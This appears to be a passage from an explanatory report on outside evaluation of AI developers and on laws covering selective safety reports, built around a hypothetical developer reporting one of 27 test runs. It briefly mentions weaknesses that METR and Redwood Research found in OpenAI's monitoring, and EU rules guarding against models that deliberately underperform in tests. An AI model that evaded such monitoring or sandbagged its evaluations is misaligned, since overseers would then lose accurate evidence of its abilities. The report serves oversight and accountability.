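On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.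 Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can't safely let evaluators in unless it can enforce its confidentiality rules, including when employees talk to evaluators. But employees who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably say less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. An evaluator might then hear fewer warnings and wrongly conclude that there are no problems. Written rules could reduce this risk if they listed the topics employees may discuss and let evaluators contact staff privately, as Anthropic did for METR in 2025. OpenAI announced its own programme of assessments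 from inside the company five weeks after the dismissals.

### Produce new evidence or verify existing claims?

Most proposals for outside evaluation assume that a developer makes a claim and the evaluator checks it. Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September 2026 that this is the wrong place to start, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' public safety claims are vague and don't cover all the important questions, so an evaluator who verified every claim would still miss whatever the companies hadn't addressed.

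She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them creatively and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She gives three reasons for publishing. Companies could learn from each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

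Cotra's example is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR's November report, published less than six weeks after her essay, fell well short of this ideal because the key evidence was redacted. Cotra had acknowledged that limited staff and trade secrets would make perfect transparency impossible.

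Verifying claims is also valuable work for outsiders, as Cotra agrees. Some claims are already precise enough to check. One was Anthropic's answer about pressure on the chain of thought, and checking it changed the report. Another concerns the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. More published research on monitoring wouldn't show whether those weaknesses have been fixed.

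Promises to slow down also need verification. Several companies have talked about pacing their development, and each would want to know that its competitors were keeping the same pace before giving up an advantage.

Published evidence can be selective too. In the hypothetical case, someone with access to the company's records would have to look for the other 26 runs. An overseer therefore needs both kinds of work. Cotra's order makes sense for questions where nobody yet knows what good evidence would look like, but the overseer can ask for verification of a simple fact, such as the number of runs, now.

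### Is a true but selective report illegal?

Outside evaluators can work inside a company only if it invites them, but laws also apply to companies that don't. To see how far the law reaches, suppose the hypothetical developer publishes this sentence: "In our safety test, the model solved 21 of 100 tasks, below the limit of 25." The sentence is true and the developer has a signed log to prove it, but it leaves out 26 other runs, most of which were above the limit.

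Lawyers call this a half-truth, as distinct from a pure omission, where someone says nothing on the subject. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. The distinction matters for AI reports because a ban on misleading statements can cover half-truths but usually not pure omissions.

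California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Because the text lists "misleading" separately from "false", a true statement can break the law. The developer's sentence about 21 tasks may well be an example if the test concerned attacks that could cause a catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The hidden runs are material because they would change the reader's conclusion about whether the model is below the limit.

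The developer would have a defence if the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An engineer who forgot the debugger and honestly reported a low score would probably be safe. A team that sincerely regarded its first 26 runs as practice might also claim this defence, although a court could doubt that its view was reasonable.

The law doesn't require a developer to list every run. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe the redactions as far as possible and keep the full text for five years. A summary can leave out the number of attempts without clearly breaking the law. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation, and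 would first have to find out about the omitted runs.

An employee could reveal the other 26 runs. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but the list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. So an engineer who told the attorney general about the runs would have clearer protection under this law than one who told the evaluator.

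**New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer can have breached it yet. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in the documents it required. The word "omissions" would have allowed a prosecutor to focus on the missing runs themselves, without having to show that leaving them out made a particular sentence misleading. The word "knowingly" would have excluded honest mistakes.

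Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Under the California approach, the omission again matters mainly if it makes the developer's statements misleading. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals more directly with how companies test. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, they must elicit a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of "under-elicitation", at least match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. A developer that tested a model without a debugger could therefore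 breach the code even if it reported the score accurately and disclosed the missing tool.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the signatory searches early and can't find a suitable evaluator. Their report to the EU's AI Office must include random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This stops a company from picking the most reassuring transcripts within a run, but it doesn't stop it from choosing which run to report.

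Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request information about other runs from a developer, though it has to think to ask. It can fine the developer for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply, whether intentionally or through negligence. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission asked for all runs of the 100 tasks and the developer sent one log, the reply would be incomplete even though the log was genuine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It has been able to use these enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026.

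The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special law on AI safety reports, so it relies on its general power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC normally presumes that claims about safety are material, and it doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive.

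The sentence about 21 tasks could therefore be deceptive on a product page if customers took it as evidence that the product was safe. The case is weaker if the sentence appears only in a technical report to a regulator, because the FTC would have to connect it to what consumers believed or bought. Saying nothing at all is even harder to treat as deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC decided that the company's failure to warn customers was unfair but not deceptive. Unfairness requires different evidence, including substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid.

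The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the company broke the law.

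An investigator with subpoena power can demand records without the company's invitation or an engineer's help. A subpoena for every record of the 100-task test would cover all 27 runs, and a company that withheld some of them could face a court order to produce them. But the subpoena would not recover the other logs if no law or earlier demand had required the company to keep them and the engineer had deleted them the morning after each run.
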